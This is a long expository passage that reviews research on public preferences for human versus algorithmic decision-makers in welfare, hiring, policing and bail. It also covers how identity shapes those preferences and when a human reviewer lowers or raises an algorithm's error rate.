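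If job seekers valued an appeal only for correcting errors, they should have valued it more when there were more errors to correct. An appeal that reversed half of all wrongful rejections would rescue 5 in 100 qualified applicants when the system wrongly rejects 10% of them, and 15 in 100 when it wrongly rejects 30%. Respondents' choices imply that each percentage point off the error rate was worth about 1.4 points, so the appeal should have been worth about 7 points at the low rate and 21 at the high one, but in the experiment its value hardly changed.

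A small or noisy survey can miss a large change, so failing to detect one doesn't prove there was none. Wang and colleagues therefore used an equivalence test. Before looking at the data, they chose 5 percentage points as the largest change they would call negligible. They then checked whether the whole 90% confidence interval lay between −5 and +5. The appeal, the opt-out, the explanation and the bias audit all passed. The appeal and the opt-out would also have passed with a limit of 3 points.

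Wang and colleagues acknowledge that people may trust appeals less as errors increase. If an employer wrongly rejects 30% of qualified applicants, people may not trust it to review those rejections well. But at the 10% error rate, the appeal was worth 15.0 points. On the same rough arithmetic, an appeal that reversed every wrongful rejection would be worth about 14. Doubt alone would therefore explain the results only if respondents thought appeals were nearly perfect at the low error rate and only about a third as effective at the high one, which is unlikely.

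This calculation assumes that going from 10% errors to none is worth as much per point as going from 30% to 10%. If people especially value a perfect record, as some forecasting experiments suggest, error correction could account for more of the appeal's value. Respondents may also have taken the offer of an appeal as a sign that the employer was better than its stated error rate suggested. Even so, if people cared only about errors, it is hard to explain why the appeal's value stayed flat.

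### Why the human's value didn't rise

The human decider was the only feature to fail the equivalence test, because its interval extends below −5. Its effect was 28.5 points at a 10% error rate, 28.9 at 20% and 23.9 at 30%. If people wanted a human decider to correct errors, the effect should have risen with the error rate, but it was lower at 30% than at 10%.

The drop may not be real. Respondents chose systems with a 30% error rate only 36% of the time, and a feature may add fewer percentage points to an option people already dislike. When Wang and colleagues measured the effects in odds instead, they found no reliable drop, so they don't conclude that a human loses value as errors rise.

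The design also tests error correction less well for the human than for the appeal. Respondents could reasonably have assumed that the stated error rate already included the human's decisions. In that case the human couldn't improve on it, so there was no reason for the human's value to rise. The 27.2 points would then measure a preference for a human who was no more accurate than the algorithm, which counts as algorithm aversion.

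Two further comparisons suggest that respondents weren't thinking mainly about catching mistakes. They slightly preferred having a human decide every case with the AI's suggestions to having a human decide only among applicants the AI had passed. Only a human who sees every case can accept someone the AI would reject, yet this preference was no stronger at higher error rates. Respondents also valued the opt-out about equally whether or not a human was already making the decision. They may have wanted a right they could use themselves, or an evaluation without any AI.

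The experiment's limits matter for anyone setting a budget. The choices were hypothetical, respondents couldn't reject both systems, and they came from an online panel that doesn't represent all job seekers. Every feature was free, and the descriptions didn't mention how long an appeal would take or how often it would succeed. A steady flow of applications also wouldn't show that applicants accept a system. On five-point scales, respondents rated their intention to apply to employers that use AI in hiring at 3.24, but the legitimacy of deciding that way at only 2.85.

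### What people would give up

Some people give up a procedural protection once it makes decisions less accurate. Nussberger, Luo and colleagues (2022), in *Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence*, studied interpretability, or whether people can understand how an AI arrives at its decisions. In one experiment, 261 Americans rated how important interpretability was for AI systems that were 60%, 70%, 80% or 90% accurate. The average rating was at least 3.72 out of 5 at every level, and only slightly lower for the more accurate systems. As with the appeal, people seemed to value interpretability largely regardless of how accurate the system was.

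Other participants then had to trade accuracy against interpretability by moving a slider between an AI that was completely accurate but impossible to explain and one that was completely explainable but not at all accurate. On average they leaned toward accuracy, both in a group of 112 and in a nationally representative group of 1,344. They leaned further that way when the stakes were high, although people had also rated interpretability as more important in high-stakes cases. In the larger group, the stakes made very little difference. The slider's extreme ends probably favored accuracy, since few people would want an AI that is not at all accurate, however explainable it is. Wang and colleagues' job seekers faced more realistic options, and they valued an explanation about as much as a 9-point cut in wrongful rejections.

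What people want also depends on the type of decision. *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* describes two UK citizens' juries, each with 18 members who considered this trade-off for five days. The jurors favored accuracy over explanations in health care, but in other fields they valued explanations at least as much, partly because explanations help people learn and improve their future prospects. A rejected job applicant can act on an explanation, whereas a patient may mostly want the diagnosis to be right.

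*Beyond algorithm aversion* (Schaap, Bosse and Hendriks Vettehen, 2025) reports three experiments on trading control for better outcomes, each with about 210 people. Participants compared a human expert with an algorithm, either of which could give them the final say or decide without them. Each promised a return of 3% or 21% in the two investment experiments, and a match accuracy of 75% or 95% in the dating experiment. The table shows how far preferences moved toward the algorithm, on a seven-point scale, when it offered the better result or the final say.

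| Decision | Better result | Final say |
|---|---|---|
| Investing imaginary money | +2.4 | +0.5 |
| Investing a real £1 | +2.0 | No reliable effect |
| Finding a date | +1.3 | +1.7 |

People cared about control over whom they would meet, but hardly at all about control over an investment. The difference arose partly because having a veto over the investment meant accepting a return of 3% instead of 21%. The real investment was also only £1, so we can infer little from it about how people would treat a pension. Still, participants were deciding about their own money and dates, so they resemble benefit claimants more than people forecasting a stranger's test score do.

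### Control for staff and control for clients

An official who reads that "people want control" could easily give control to the wrong people. The forecasting experiments suggest that caseworkers will use an algorithm more willingly if they can adjust its results a little, and that tightly limiting those adjustments protects accuracy when caseworkers know nothing the algorithm doesn't. The experiments don't show that claimants feel more in control when a caseworker can override the result.

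Wang and colleagues cite two experiments on loans. Yurrita and colleagues (2023) found that people valued being able to contest a loan decision, but that adding a human supervisor didn't change how fair they thought the decision was. The job seekers valued a human far more, perhaps because the human made the decision in their case instead of supervising it. Lyons and colleagues (2022) found that rejected borrowers cared more about the type and speed of a review than about who carried it out.

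John Wilson's family tried to move him up the queue for aged care, but the process was too slow. The override that the Ombudsman recommended would have helped him only if a delegate had noticed that his priority was wrong. Otherwise, his daughter would still have needed a way to get his case reviewed in less than 90 days.

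## Checking whether identity explains it

Clients who know the same error rates and have the same right to appeal may still disagree about whether they want a human to decide. A department might attribute this to identity, which could mean three things. A person's own group, such as a party or an age bracket, may predict how strongly they want a human. The group of the person likely to decide the case may also predict it, if a claimant expects a caseworker of another race to treat them worse. Or the task may be part of someone's identity, as baking bread is for a keen baker.

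### The parties trade places

In Bansak and Paulson's experiment, Democrats favored human judges over equally good algorithms by 4.5 percentage points, and Republicans favored them by 12.7 points. For bank loans, Republicans' preference for human decision-makers was also about twice as strong as Democrats'.

Beliefs about performance divided people far more than party did. The human's advantage was 38 points larger among respondents who believed human judges do better in the real world than among those who believed algorithms do. It differed by only 8 points between the parties.

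Since that experiment, Republicans have become the party more favorable to AI. According to Rutgers University, 56% of Democrats and 45% of Republicans were confident in late 2024 that AI would act in the public interest. By August 2026, confidence had fallen to 44% among Democrats and risen to 56% among Republicans. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports that 53% of Democrats now call the risks of AI very serious, compared with 29% of Republicans.

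*Support for AI Development* (Jones 2024, updated June 2026) dates the switch more precisely. Since April 2024, its automated survey has asked a new group of 11 Americans each day whether they support further development of AI. Republicans' average support has exceeded Democrats' since December 2024, the month after Republicans won the presidency and both houses of Congress.

These later party figures are about AI in general, so they don't show whether the preference for human deciders has switched too. A Republican can believe that AI is good for the country and still want a human judge. The parties remain close on regulation, with 62% of Democrats and 57% of Republicans in the Rutgers survey wanting AI strictly regulated. But an official who expects Republican districts to object most to an algorithm is relying on survey answers from before the switch.

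### Do people borrow their group's fears?

Dan Kahan, a law professor at Yale, developed the best-known theory of why groups disagree about risks. The theory, called cultural cognition, is that people tend to adopt beliefs about risk that fit their group's values. It sorts people by whether they favor hierarchy or equality, and by whether they put the individual or the community first. Someone who prizes free enterprise, for example, has a motive to doubt that a factory's emissions are dangerous, because accepting the danger would justify regulation. They have little reason to resist that motive, since one person's opinion doesn't change the climate but an unpopular one can lose them friends. If attitudes to algorithms work this way, publishing error rates will do little to bring opposing groups closer to agreement.

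The main criticism is that groups could disagree just as much without any such motive. People in different groups hear different news and trust different experts, so they can reach different conclusions while reasoning honestly from what they know. To tell the two explanations apart, researchers would need to know what people believed and whom they trusted before they saw the evidence.

The party reversal is awkward for the theory in its simplest form. People's views on hierarchy and community tend to change slowly, yet the parties swapped positions on AI in less than two years. Jones suggests another explanation, that partisans support a powerful new technology more when their own party holds power. A defender of cultural cognition could answer that AI has come to stand for something different since 2024, so the same values now point the other way. That may be true, but a theory that fits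 either result can't tell an official which party will object next year. (Some of the switch may also come from people who changed party and kept their opinion of AI, since the daily survey never returns to the same person.)

The theory also doesn't explain why the parties agree so closely on regulation, and it doesn't fit well with Bansak and Paulson's finding that Democrats and Republicans made similar trade-offs between the measures of performance. The one difference was that Democrats minded the wrongful jailing of minority defendants more than that of white defendants, while Republicans weighed the two about equally.

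### Age, gender and other weak predictors

Women tend to be more worried about AI than men, and this is one of the more consistent findings. *Trust, Experience, and Innovation* (Palm, Kingsland and Bolsen, 2025) reviews several surveys that found this difference, and the same difference appears in Jones's data.

Age is a less reliable predictor of attitudes toward AI. Most of the surveys that Palm and colleagues review found older people more skeptical. In Jones's data, older respondents support AI more than younger ones, and increasingly so. Navigator Research's *Americans Are Divided on AI but Few Approve of Trump’s Handling* (2026) also reports that older men view AI more favorably than Americans overall. Only about 400 of Jones's 8,551 respondents were 65 or over, and they may be unusually comfortable with computers because Jones recruits from a website where people answer surveys for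 pay. Still, a department for older people shouldn't assume that its clients are the most hostile to software.

Other characteristics predict even less. Palm and colleagues report inconsistent results for education and income. On race, they cite one study in which Black respondents were less likely than others to choose an AI over a human health provider, and another that found no difference between Black and white respondents in trust in predictive policing. On religion, one study found that devout Polish students feared AI more, while another found that thinking about God made people readier to accept an AI's recommendations. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which analyzed public preferences on regulating AI using 14,239 observations, found that left-right ideology was also a weak predictor, whereas seeing AI as a high risk was a clear one.

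General willingness to take risks predicts support for AI better than most of these traits do. Jones asked people to rate theirs from 0 to 10. Each extra point went with 0.2 points more support for AI on a seven-point scale, so the most and least cautious people were about two points apart. People who said most others can be trusted were only 0.2 points more supportive than those who said you can't be too careful.

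Experience with AI has mixed effects. Most of the studies that Palm and colleagues review link experience to more favorable attitudes, except toward autonomous weapons. But in the Rutgers survey, 48% of daily users were worried about AI, compared with half of all adults. Although 82% of daily users said they understood the basics of AI, daily users as a group scored 49% on a test of facts about it, compared with 48% for everyone.

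There is less evidence about differences between countries. A majority preferred humans in the six-country survey described earlier. In two similar experiments on hospital triage, Americans averaged 2.04 and Singaporean students 1.96 on a scale from 1 (definitely the human doctor) to 5 (definitely the algorithm).

### Who the human is likely to be

Those triage experiments were actually designed to test whether people want an algorithm more when they have reason to expect unfair treatment from a human. In *Threat of racial and economic inequality increases preference for algorithm decision-making* (Bigman, Yam and colleagues, 2021), participants imagined having severe shortness of breath during the COVID-19 pandemic and choosing between a hospital where a doctor decided who got priority and one where an algorithm did. Half of them first read about unequal outcomes. In the first American experiment,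 they read that African Americans were 33% of Chicago's population but 72% of its COVID-19 deaths, and that white doctors may under-diagnose Black patients.

| Experiment and group | Without the information | With the information |
|---|---|---|
| First US experiment, Black participants | 2.02 | 3.09 |
| First US experiment, white participants | 2.06 | 2.40 |
| Second US experiment, Black participants | 2.05 | 2.60 |
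| Second US experiment, white participants | 2.00 | 2.17 |

Without the information, Black and white participants wanted a human about equally, so race alone predicted almost nothing here. Preferences depended on whether people had just been reminded that doctors might treat them worse. Even after that reminder, Black participants in the first experiment moved only to the middle of the scale.

In a further experiment, 860 Americans had to pick one hospital. The information, which no longer mentioned biased doctors, raised the share choosing the algorithm from 21% to 33% among Black, Latino and Indigenous participants, and from 17% to 20% among white participants. The increase among white participants could be due to chance. The difference between the two increases could also be due to chance, both here and in the second US experiment, so it is uncertain whether the information affects minorities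 more. The overall effect in these two experiments was also not statistically significant when Bigman and colleagues included people who had failed the attention and comprehension checks.

*Representative Bureaucracy and Attitudes Toward Automated Decision Making* (Miller and Keiser, 2021) varied the race of the human decision-makers. Participants read an invented news story about a town choosing between police officers and a red-light camera for a dangerous intersection, with a photograph of either two Black officers or two white ones. Among Black participants, 43% preferred the camera when the officers were Black and 59% when they were white, according to Université Laval's French summary, *Bureaucratie représentative et attitudes envers la prise de décision automatisée*. The photograph made no significant difference to white participants.

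Black participants also worried about being searched, which a camera can't do. When the photograph showed white officers, 36% ranked the chance of being searched among the two most important factors in judging fairness, compared with 16% when it showed Black officers. But only 116 of the 394 participants were Black. If they were split evenly between the two photographs, the difference has a margin of error of about 18 points, so its true size is very uncertain.

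The result doesn't fully hold in welfare offices. Gaozhao and Wright (2022), in *Bureaucrat or Artificial Intelligence*, had 970 Americans choose who should check their benefit applications for eligibility and completeness. Black participants favored a government employee over an algorithm by 16.6 points and white participants by 11.6. Black participants also preferred a Black employee to other employees by more than 10 points. When the only human option was not Black, they had no clear preference between that person and the algorithm, although Gaozhao and Wright had predicted they would choose the algorithm. This may be because a paperwork check carries none of the danger of a police stop.

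People who expect a biased human can thus have good reasons to want a machine. Suppose a fifth of applicants are from a minority, and caseworkers wrongly reject 3% of majority applicants and 8% of minority applicants, for an overall error rate of 4%. An algorithm that errs in 5% of cases in both groups is worse on average but better for minority applicants. If majority applicants ask for a caseworker and minority applicants ask for the algorithm, each group's demand matches the risk it faces.

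### When the machine has learned the bias

The minority's hope is better founded for some machines than for others. A red-light camera applies one rule to every car, can't pick out drivers by race, and isn't trained on officers' past tickets, but people still decide where to put it. *The Policy of Enforcement* compared camera citations with census data and found that the racial mix of the cited drivers matched that of the areas where they lived. Minorities were still over-represented compared with the area around the cameras.

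An algorithm trained on past decisions can reproduce the bias that people want to escape. Suppose two groups each have 1,000 applicants, 600 of whom deserve a benefit, and past officials approved all 600 in the first group but only 450 in the second. A model that learns to predict those officials' decisions will approve about 450 in the second group as well. Deleting race from the data won't help much if the applicants' postcodes reveal it. The agency may also miss the problem if it tests the model against past decisions, because a model that copies them perfectly will score 100%.

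Training the model on actual outcomes, such as whether borrowers repaid, avoids some of this. But the agency has no outcomes for the 150 people whom officials wrongly turned away, and outcomes can themselves be biased measures. Bigman and colleagues argue that algorithms are generally less biased than humans and easier to correct, but also cite algorithms that systematically underdiagnosed Black patients. Participants in their experiments could not know which kind of algorithm the hospital used.

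Telling people about human bias can therefore increase support for a machine with the same bias. In a survey experiment, *Can a racial justice frame help overcome opposition to automated enforcement* found that presenting traffic cameras as a way to reduce racial bias multiplied the odds of support by 1.88, which would raise support from 50% to 65%. An agency that uses this argument for a trained model should publish the model's error rates for each group.

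### Work that people see as their own

The third kind of identity is tied to the task. *Man Versus Machine* (Leung, Paolacci and Puntoni, 2018) argues that people resist automation when it keeps them from taking credit for something that defines them. In one of its six studies, 45% of people who strongly identified with fishing chose an automated rod, compared with 61% of the comparison group. In another, 78% of students accepted a free automated feature for a bicycle, but only 66% did after the researchers reminded them of their identity as cyclists.

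People who identify with an activity object to automating the skilled part of it. Committed bakers were much less willing than others to borrow a machine that replaced a baker's skill, but nearly as willing when the automated step took little skill. People who identified with cooking disliked a cooking machine when its description suggested it replaced their skill, but not when the description left room for that skill.

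Few people take pride in being assessed for a pension, so identity probably explains little of what claimants want. It may explain more of what assessors want. A nurse who used to judge how much care someone needs, and who now types answers into a form, has lost the part of the job that took training. Leung and colleagues studied hobbies and consumer products, so extending their result to professionals is an inference. If it holds, staff will defend their role both because they know things the software misses and because the role matters to them, and either motive can produce the same complaint. A department can separate the two by recording when staff disagree with the algorithm and checking later whether the staff were right.

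### How much identity adds

In the same experiments, people's group memberships usually mattered less than what they believed or learned about the decider. The table shows differences in percentage points, which can be compared only within each study.

| Study | Difference between groups of people | Difference linked to the decider |
|---|---|---|
| Bansak and Paulson, pretrial release | 8 (Republicans and Democrats) | 38 (people who think humans perform better and people who think algorithms do) |
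| Gaozhao and Wright, benefits | 5 (Black and white participants) | 30 (reviewers with 5–6 years of training and those with less than one) |
| Bigman and colleagues, choice of hospital | 8 (minority and white participants) | 7 (people told and not told about unequal death rates) |

The 38 points overstate the effect of beliefs if people who already like humans tend to say that humans perform better. Beliefs about performance may also come partly from a person's group, through its news sources or its members' experience of officials. If so, identity has an indirect influence that the first column does not include. The training figure has neither problem, because the researchers varied training at random. It is about three times the 10-point advantage that participants gave a human over an algorithm.

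When one group of clients asks for a human far more often than another, a department should therefore first check its own case files for differences in error rates. If the algorithm makes more mistakes in that group's cases, or the caseworkers make fewer, the difference in demand needs no cultural explanation.

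## Measuring what a human reviewer adds

A department that knows why its clients want a human still doesn't know whether the human would prevent any harm. To find out, it needs the error rates of a human alone, the algorithm alone (pA) and the algorithm with a human reviewer (pAH) on the same kind of case. Comparing pA with pAH shows what the reviewer adds, but most experiments on AI assistance never measure pA.

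### Three error rates from the same cases

Researchers usually test a decision aid by giving it to some people and withholding it from others, which shows whether the tool improves people's decisions. An official considering whether to require a human reviewer needs to know whether people improve the tool's decisions, and they may not, even when the tool improves theirs.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) give an example in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* Participants in one set of experiments had to spot fake hotel reviews or classify pictures of birds, with help from an AI that was right 73% of the time on both tasks. Their results, converted into error rates, look like this:

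| Task | Human alone | AI alone | Both together | Effect of giving the human the AI | Effect of adding the human to the AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake hotel reviews | 45% | 27% | 31% | 14 points fewer errors | 4 points more errors |
| Birds | 19% | 27% | 10% | 9 points fewer errors | 17 points fewer errors |

A website that required a person to make the final decision about the hotel reviews would have raised its error rate from 27% with the AI alone to 31%. A study that compared only people with and without the AI would have missed this increase, because people did better with the AI than without it.

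### From Meehl to generative AI

The psychologist Paul Meehl set the pattern for this research in *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), which compared experts' judgments with predictions from a formula. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) traces a long line of research from Meehl through Dawes and colleagues (1989) to Grove and colleagues (2000), who reviewed the 136 studies mentioned earlier. This research finds that statistical models generally predict better than people. These comparisons are a reason to doubt a human who decides alone, but they don't show what happens when a human sees the formula's answer and can change it.

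Vaccaro and colleagues' meta-analysis pools 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, all of which measured the performance of the human alone, the AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination beat the human alone by 0.64 standard deviations but fell short of whichever was better alone by 0.23 (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39).

The more useful result for an official is that the effect of combining a human with an AI depended on which performed better alone. When the AI was better, adding the human made the results worse than the AI's by 0.54, but when the human was better, the combination beat the human alone by 0.46. In more than 95% of the systems, a human made the final decision after receiving the AI's input. The losses also occurred in tasks where people chose from a fixed set of options, as they do in most decisions about benefits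 or loans. Tasks such as writing showed a gain of 0.19, which could be due to chance.

Part of the average shortfall may come from the benchmark. If a human and an AI are equally good, one will still score higher by luck in a small experiment, and the combination has to beat that score. But this is unlikely to explain a gap as wide as the one between −0.54 and 0.46. Similarly, people with AI help did not become more accurate than the AI in any of the earlier face-matching studies that *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming* discusses.

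In October 2026, the same team published *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), an update that covers only generative AI. It includes 1,955 results from 420 papers, and people with AI again did better than people alone, by 0.53. Only 171 of the results, fewer than 9%, come from experiments that also tested the AI alone. In those, people with AI did worse than the better of people alone and AI alone, by 0.35 (0.18 to 0.52), or by 0.20 without the outliers.

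The two analyses share almost no studies, so the update is close to an independent confirmation. AI agents found the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked samples of 30 papers at each step. The update includes only peer-reviewed experiments, which take time to publish, so few participants can have used the newest models. If those models outperform people at more tasks, the earlier pattern suggests that human reviewers will worsen the results more often.

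### Why a good algorithm is harder to review

Some arithmetic helps explain why reviewers do worse with better algorithms. Let c be the share of the algorithm's wrong outputs that a reviewer corrects, and f the share of its correct outputs that the reviewer wrongly changes. Then:

pAH = pA × (1 − c) + (1 − pA) × f

Suppose a reviewer corrects half of the wrong outputs and spoils 5% of the correct ones. If the algorithm errs in 30% of cases, the reviewer lowers the error rate to 18.5%. If it errs in 4%, the same reviewer raises the rate to 6.8%, because there are few errors to correct and many correct outputs to spoil. The reviewer lowers the error rate only if the algorithm errs in more than about 9% of cases. To improve on the 4% algorithm while still correcting half of its errors, the reviewer would have to spoil fewer than one in 48 correct outputs.

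This makes some official guidance on oversight look risky. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) describes guidance from European and British regulators under which a decision may count as fully automated if reviewers agree with the algorithm too often, so reviewers have to disagree regularly to show that their review is real.

But suppose the decision is yes or no, the algorithm errs in 4% of cases and the reviewer overrides 10%. Even a reviewer who catches every error must be wrong in six overrides out of ten, and the error rate rises from 4% to 6%. Whenever reviewers override more than twice as many cases as the algorithm gets wrong, they are certain to add errors. (A low override rate proves little either, since a reviewer who approves everything has the lowest rate of all.)

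### How review goes wrong

The best-known failure is automation bias, which means accepting a machine's output without enough checking. Green writes that people may fail to act because the system raised no alarm, or may follow its advice despite evidence that it is wrong. For example, London police using live facial recognition judged its matches to be correct three times as often as they were. Automation bias persists even after people are trained and explicitly told to verify the output. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) reviews research showing that complex tasks and time pressure may make the bias worse, while having to answer to others for a decision reduces it.

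Reviewers who don't defer to the machine can fail by overriding it in the wrong cases. Green bases this on experiments that he and Yiling Chen published in 2019 and on similar work. An algorithm's advice can make people's predictions more accurate, but people struggle to judge how good the advice is and typically depart from it at the wrong times. Reviewers may also have no information to add. The participants in Sele and Chugunova's forecasting experiment, who corrected the worst forecasts least, saw only the facts that the algorithm had already used.

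People can also follow advice selectively, accepting it when it fits a stereotype and dismissing it when it doesn't. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023) call this "selective adherence" in their work on public officials. It could make decisions unfair even when the algorithm treats every group alike. Green and Chen found racial bias in how people used an algorithm's advice, and Green cites research in which American judges were often harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same risk score. These findings don't prove that stereotypes were the cause. Still, an agency that publishes error rates by group should measure them both before and after the human decides.

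Green surveyed 41 laws, guidelines and other policy documents on human oversight. Some restrict decisions made "solely" by machine, but an agency can get around that restriction by adding a person who signs everything. Others call for human discretion, and the strictest call for "meaningful" oversight without defining it. Green concludes that people can't reliably provide the oversight these policies call for. As a result, the policies make a faulty algorithm look safe and shift the blame for its errors onto front-line staff. Green would instead require agencies to show, before they adopt an algorithm, that the planned oversight works.

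### Which errors reviewers catch

A more recent experiment shows that reviewers do catch errors, though unevenly. In *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), 2,784 people checked greenhouse gas figures that an AI had supposedly copied from company reports. The researchers had prepared the figures themselves, so they knew which were wrong.

| What was wrong with the figure | Share of reviewers who caught it |
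|---|---|
| Misspelled, such as with two digits confused | 82% |
| Taken from the wrong year or category | About 77% |
| Broke a rule in the instructions | 31% |

Reviewers were best at catching mistakes that a second program could probably find, and worst at catching those that required understanding. Only 21% accepted a correct figure that looked wrong to anyone who didn't know a technical distinction. The reviewers were ordinary people working online, so trained caseworkers might do better with rules they apply every day.

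Overall, reviewers were right about two-thirds of the time. Only three of the seven AI figures that counted toward their scores were correct, so accepting them all would have given an accuracy of 43%. The reviewers therefore improved accuracy a great deal, but the AI they were reviewing was wrong more often than not, and no department should use one that inaccurate.

The experiment also tested several ways to make people more careful. A bonus for the most accurate tenth made no meaningful difference. When reviewers had to supply the right figure for every error they reported, they made fewer corrections but were slightly more accurate (68% instead of 66%) because they wrongly changed fewer correct figures. People who were skeptical of AI were more accurate than people who liked it, since they missed fewer errors. A department that asks for volunteers to work with its new software may therefore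 get its least careful reviewers.

It may also matter whether reviewers form their own opinion before or after seeing the AI's assessment. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* reports two experiments in which people assessed testimony in a legal setting. When the AI was wrong, people judged more accurately if they gave their own opinion before seeing its assessment. When the AI was right, seeing its assessment first seemed to help in the smaller experiment but made no reliable difference in the larger one.

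### Experts who were not swayed

Professionals with plenty of other information don't necessarily defer to a score. Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, a field experiment with 19,545 applications to a selective American university. They built two models that predicted admission about equally well but gave 73% of applicants different scores on a scale from 1 to 10. Admissions officers saw one of the two scores, chosen at random.

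Among applicants on whom the models disagreed, seeing the higher score raised the chance of admission by 0.42 percentage points, which could be due to random variation. Lee and colleagues conclude that the data rule out effects larger than about one point. But only about 4% of these applicants got in, so a one-point effect would have raised their chances by roughly a quarter.

The experiment can't show whether the officers made good decisions, because there is no agreed right answer about whom to admit. It also doesn't show why the score mattered so little. The officers may have weighed it sensibly and discounted small differences, or ignored it. If they ignored it, they were deciding alone while the university paid for an algorithm that had no effect. The score was only a rough guide to which applications deserved attention, so officers might respond more to a direct recommendation.

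### When a reviewer helps

*Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Steyvers and Kumar, 2023) defines complementarity as a human and an AI performing better together than either does alone. To achieve it, people have to recognize when to rely on the AI. They are more likely to recognize this if they have information the AI lacks.

Child-welfare hotlines in the United States provide some evidence. Lee and colleagues describe a study of Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where call screeners used an algorithm's risk scores to help decide which reports to investigate. If the algorithm alone had decided, Black children would have been 20 percentage points more likely than white children to be investigated, but the screeners narrowed the gap to 9 points. De-Arteaga and colleagues found that hotline workers were less likely to follow a score when it misstated the risk, even though they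 needed a supervisor's approval to override it. This is an important exception to Green's conclusion, and Green acknowledges it. The workers could probably spot bad scores because they had the caller's account as well as the data.

Giving reviewers more of the same data may not be enough for them to match an algorithm. In *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020) found that algorithms also beat people at predicting reoffending when both had a richer set of recorded risk factors. The algorithms' lead was especially large when people didn't immediately learn whether each prediction was right. A department that wants better reviewers should therefore send them the outcomes of their past cases, including those where they overruled the algorithm.

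A reviewer can also help by making different mistakes from the algorithm. Suppose an algorithm errs in 4% of yes-or-no cases and a caseworker, deciding separately, errs in 10%. If their errors are unrelated, both are wrong in only 0.4% of cases, and they disagree in 13.2%. Someone who could settle every disagreement correctly would cut the error rate to 0.4%. But always siding with the algorithm would settle 73% of the disagreements correctly, so the person who settles them must beat that rate to improve on the algorithm. If the caseworker makes every mistake that the algorithm makes, comparing their decisions catches none of the algorithm's errors.

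In the theoretical paper *Human-AI Collaboration with Misaligned Preferences*, Song, Shahkar and colleagues (2025) prove that software that narrows down a person's options can sometimes lead to a better choice by offering a worse selection. In their example, a driver has three possible routes and mistakes the second-best for the best 10% of the time. If a map offers the two best routes, the driver can still make this mistake. If it offers the best and the worst, the driver always picks the best. An agency that screens applicants with software might therefore gain little if the software ranks people just as its staff do.

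Finally, an agency can send reviewers only the cases in which they are likely to help. Take the reviewer who corrects half of the wrong outputs and spoils 5% of the correct ones, and suppose the algorithm can flag the tenth of its cases about which it is least certain. If 60% of its errors are among them, the reviewer's effect differs sharply between the two groups:

| Cases | Number | Errors without review | Errors with review |
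|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged as uncertain | 10,000 | 2,400 | 1,580 |
| All others | 90,000 | 1,600 | 5,220 |

Reviewing every case raises the total from 4,000 errors to 6,800, while reviewing only the flagged cases lowers it to 3,180 and takes a tenth of the work. This reduction depends on the algorithm having lower confidence in the cases it is likely to get wrong. Reviewing only flagged cases wouldn't have helped the Australians with motor neurone disease if the aged-care algorithm had been as confident about their cases as about everyone else's.

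There is little direct evidence on dividing work between people and AI. Only three of the experiments in the 2024 meta-analysis assigned people and AI separate parts of a task in advance, and their average gain of 0.22 could be due to chance. In the 2026 update, Vaccaro and colleagues found better results when humans and AI divided the work, but they warn that this comparison between studies doesn't prove the division caused the improvement.

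### Outcomes that nobody sees

All of this depends on knowing which decisions were wrong, and an agency often can't know, because it can't see what would have happened if it had decided differently. When a parole board keeps a prisoner in custody, for example, it can't observe whether the prisoner would have reoffended if released. Researchers call this the selective labels problem.

*Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) gives an example from lending. As a graduate student, D'Amour advised a company that wanted to test an AI on its loan officers' past decisions. The company could use repayment records to judge the cases in which an officer had approved a loan that the AI would have refused, but not those in which an officer had refused a loan that the AI would have approved.

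The problem affects the error rates of both humans and algorithms. A lender cannot see which of the people it refused would have repaid, so if it counts only defaults, it will overrate whichever of the two refuses more people.

*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg et al., 2018) partly gets around this by using differences between lenient and strict judges. Suppose a court assigns similar defendants to judges at random, and a lenient judge releases 90 out of 100 while a strict one releases 80. The court knows how the lenient judge's 90 behaved after release. Researchers can have the algorithm pick 10 of them to detain, then compare the remaining 80 with the 80 whom the strict judge released. If fewer of the algorithm's 80 committed crimes, it chose better than the strict judge. But researchers still don't know how the 10 people whom the lenient judge detained would have behaved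 if released. The method also compares the algorithm with judges who decide without it, so it doesn't provide pAH.

*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) analyzes a randomized trial of 1,891 cases in Dane County, Wisconsin, where judges decided whether to require cash bail. The judges saw an algorithm's recommendation in a random half of the cases.

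In a hypothetical trial of this kind with 1,000 people in each half, judges who don't see the recommendation release 700 people without bail, of whom 600 behave and 100 offend. Judges who see it release 750, of whom 640 behave and 110 offend. Because the halves are random, each should contain about the same number of people who would behave if released. The judges who saw the recommendation must therefore have wrongly required bail from about 40 fewer of them. They also released 10 more people who offended, so they made about 30 fewer errors in total. This difference can be calculated without knowing how many people had to post bail unnecessarily in either half.

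This method can measure exactly what the tool adds to the judge's decisions, and in Dane County the tool did not reliably improve them. It can't measure exactly what the judge adds to the tool, because the algorithm never decided a case alone. In 70 of the 948 cases where judges saw the recommendation (7.4%), the algorithm recommended release without cash bail but the judge required cash bail. We don't know how many of these defendants would have offended if released without it, so the judges could have been right in all 70 cases or in none. These cases alone leave a range of 14.8 percentage points for the difference between the judges' error rate and the algorithm's.

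Ben-Michael and colleagues narrow this range with data from the other half of the trial, and they could still conclude that the algorithm alone would have required unnecessary bail more often than the judges did. If the difference between judge and algorithm had been smaller, the range might have left open whether human review helped or did harm.

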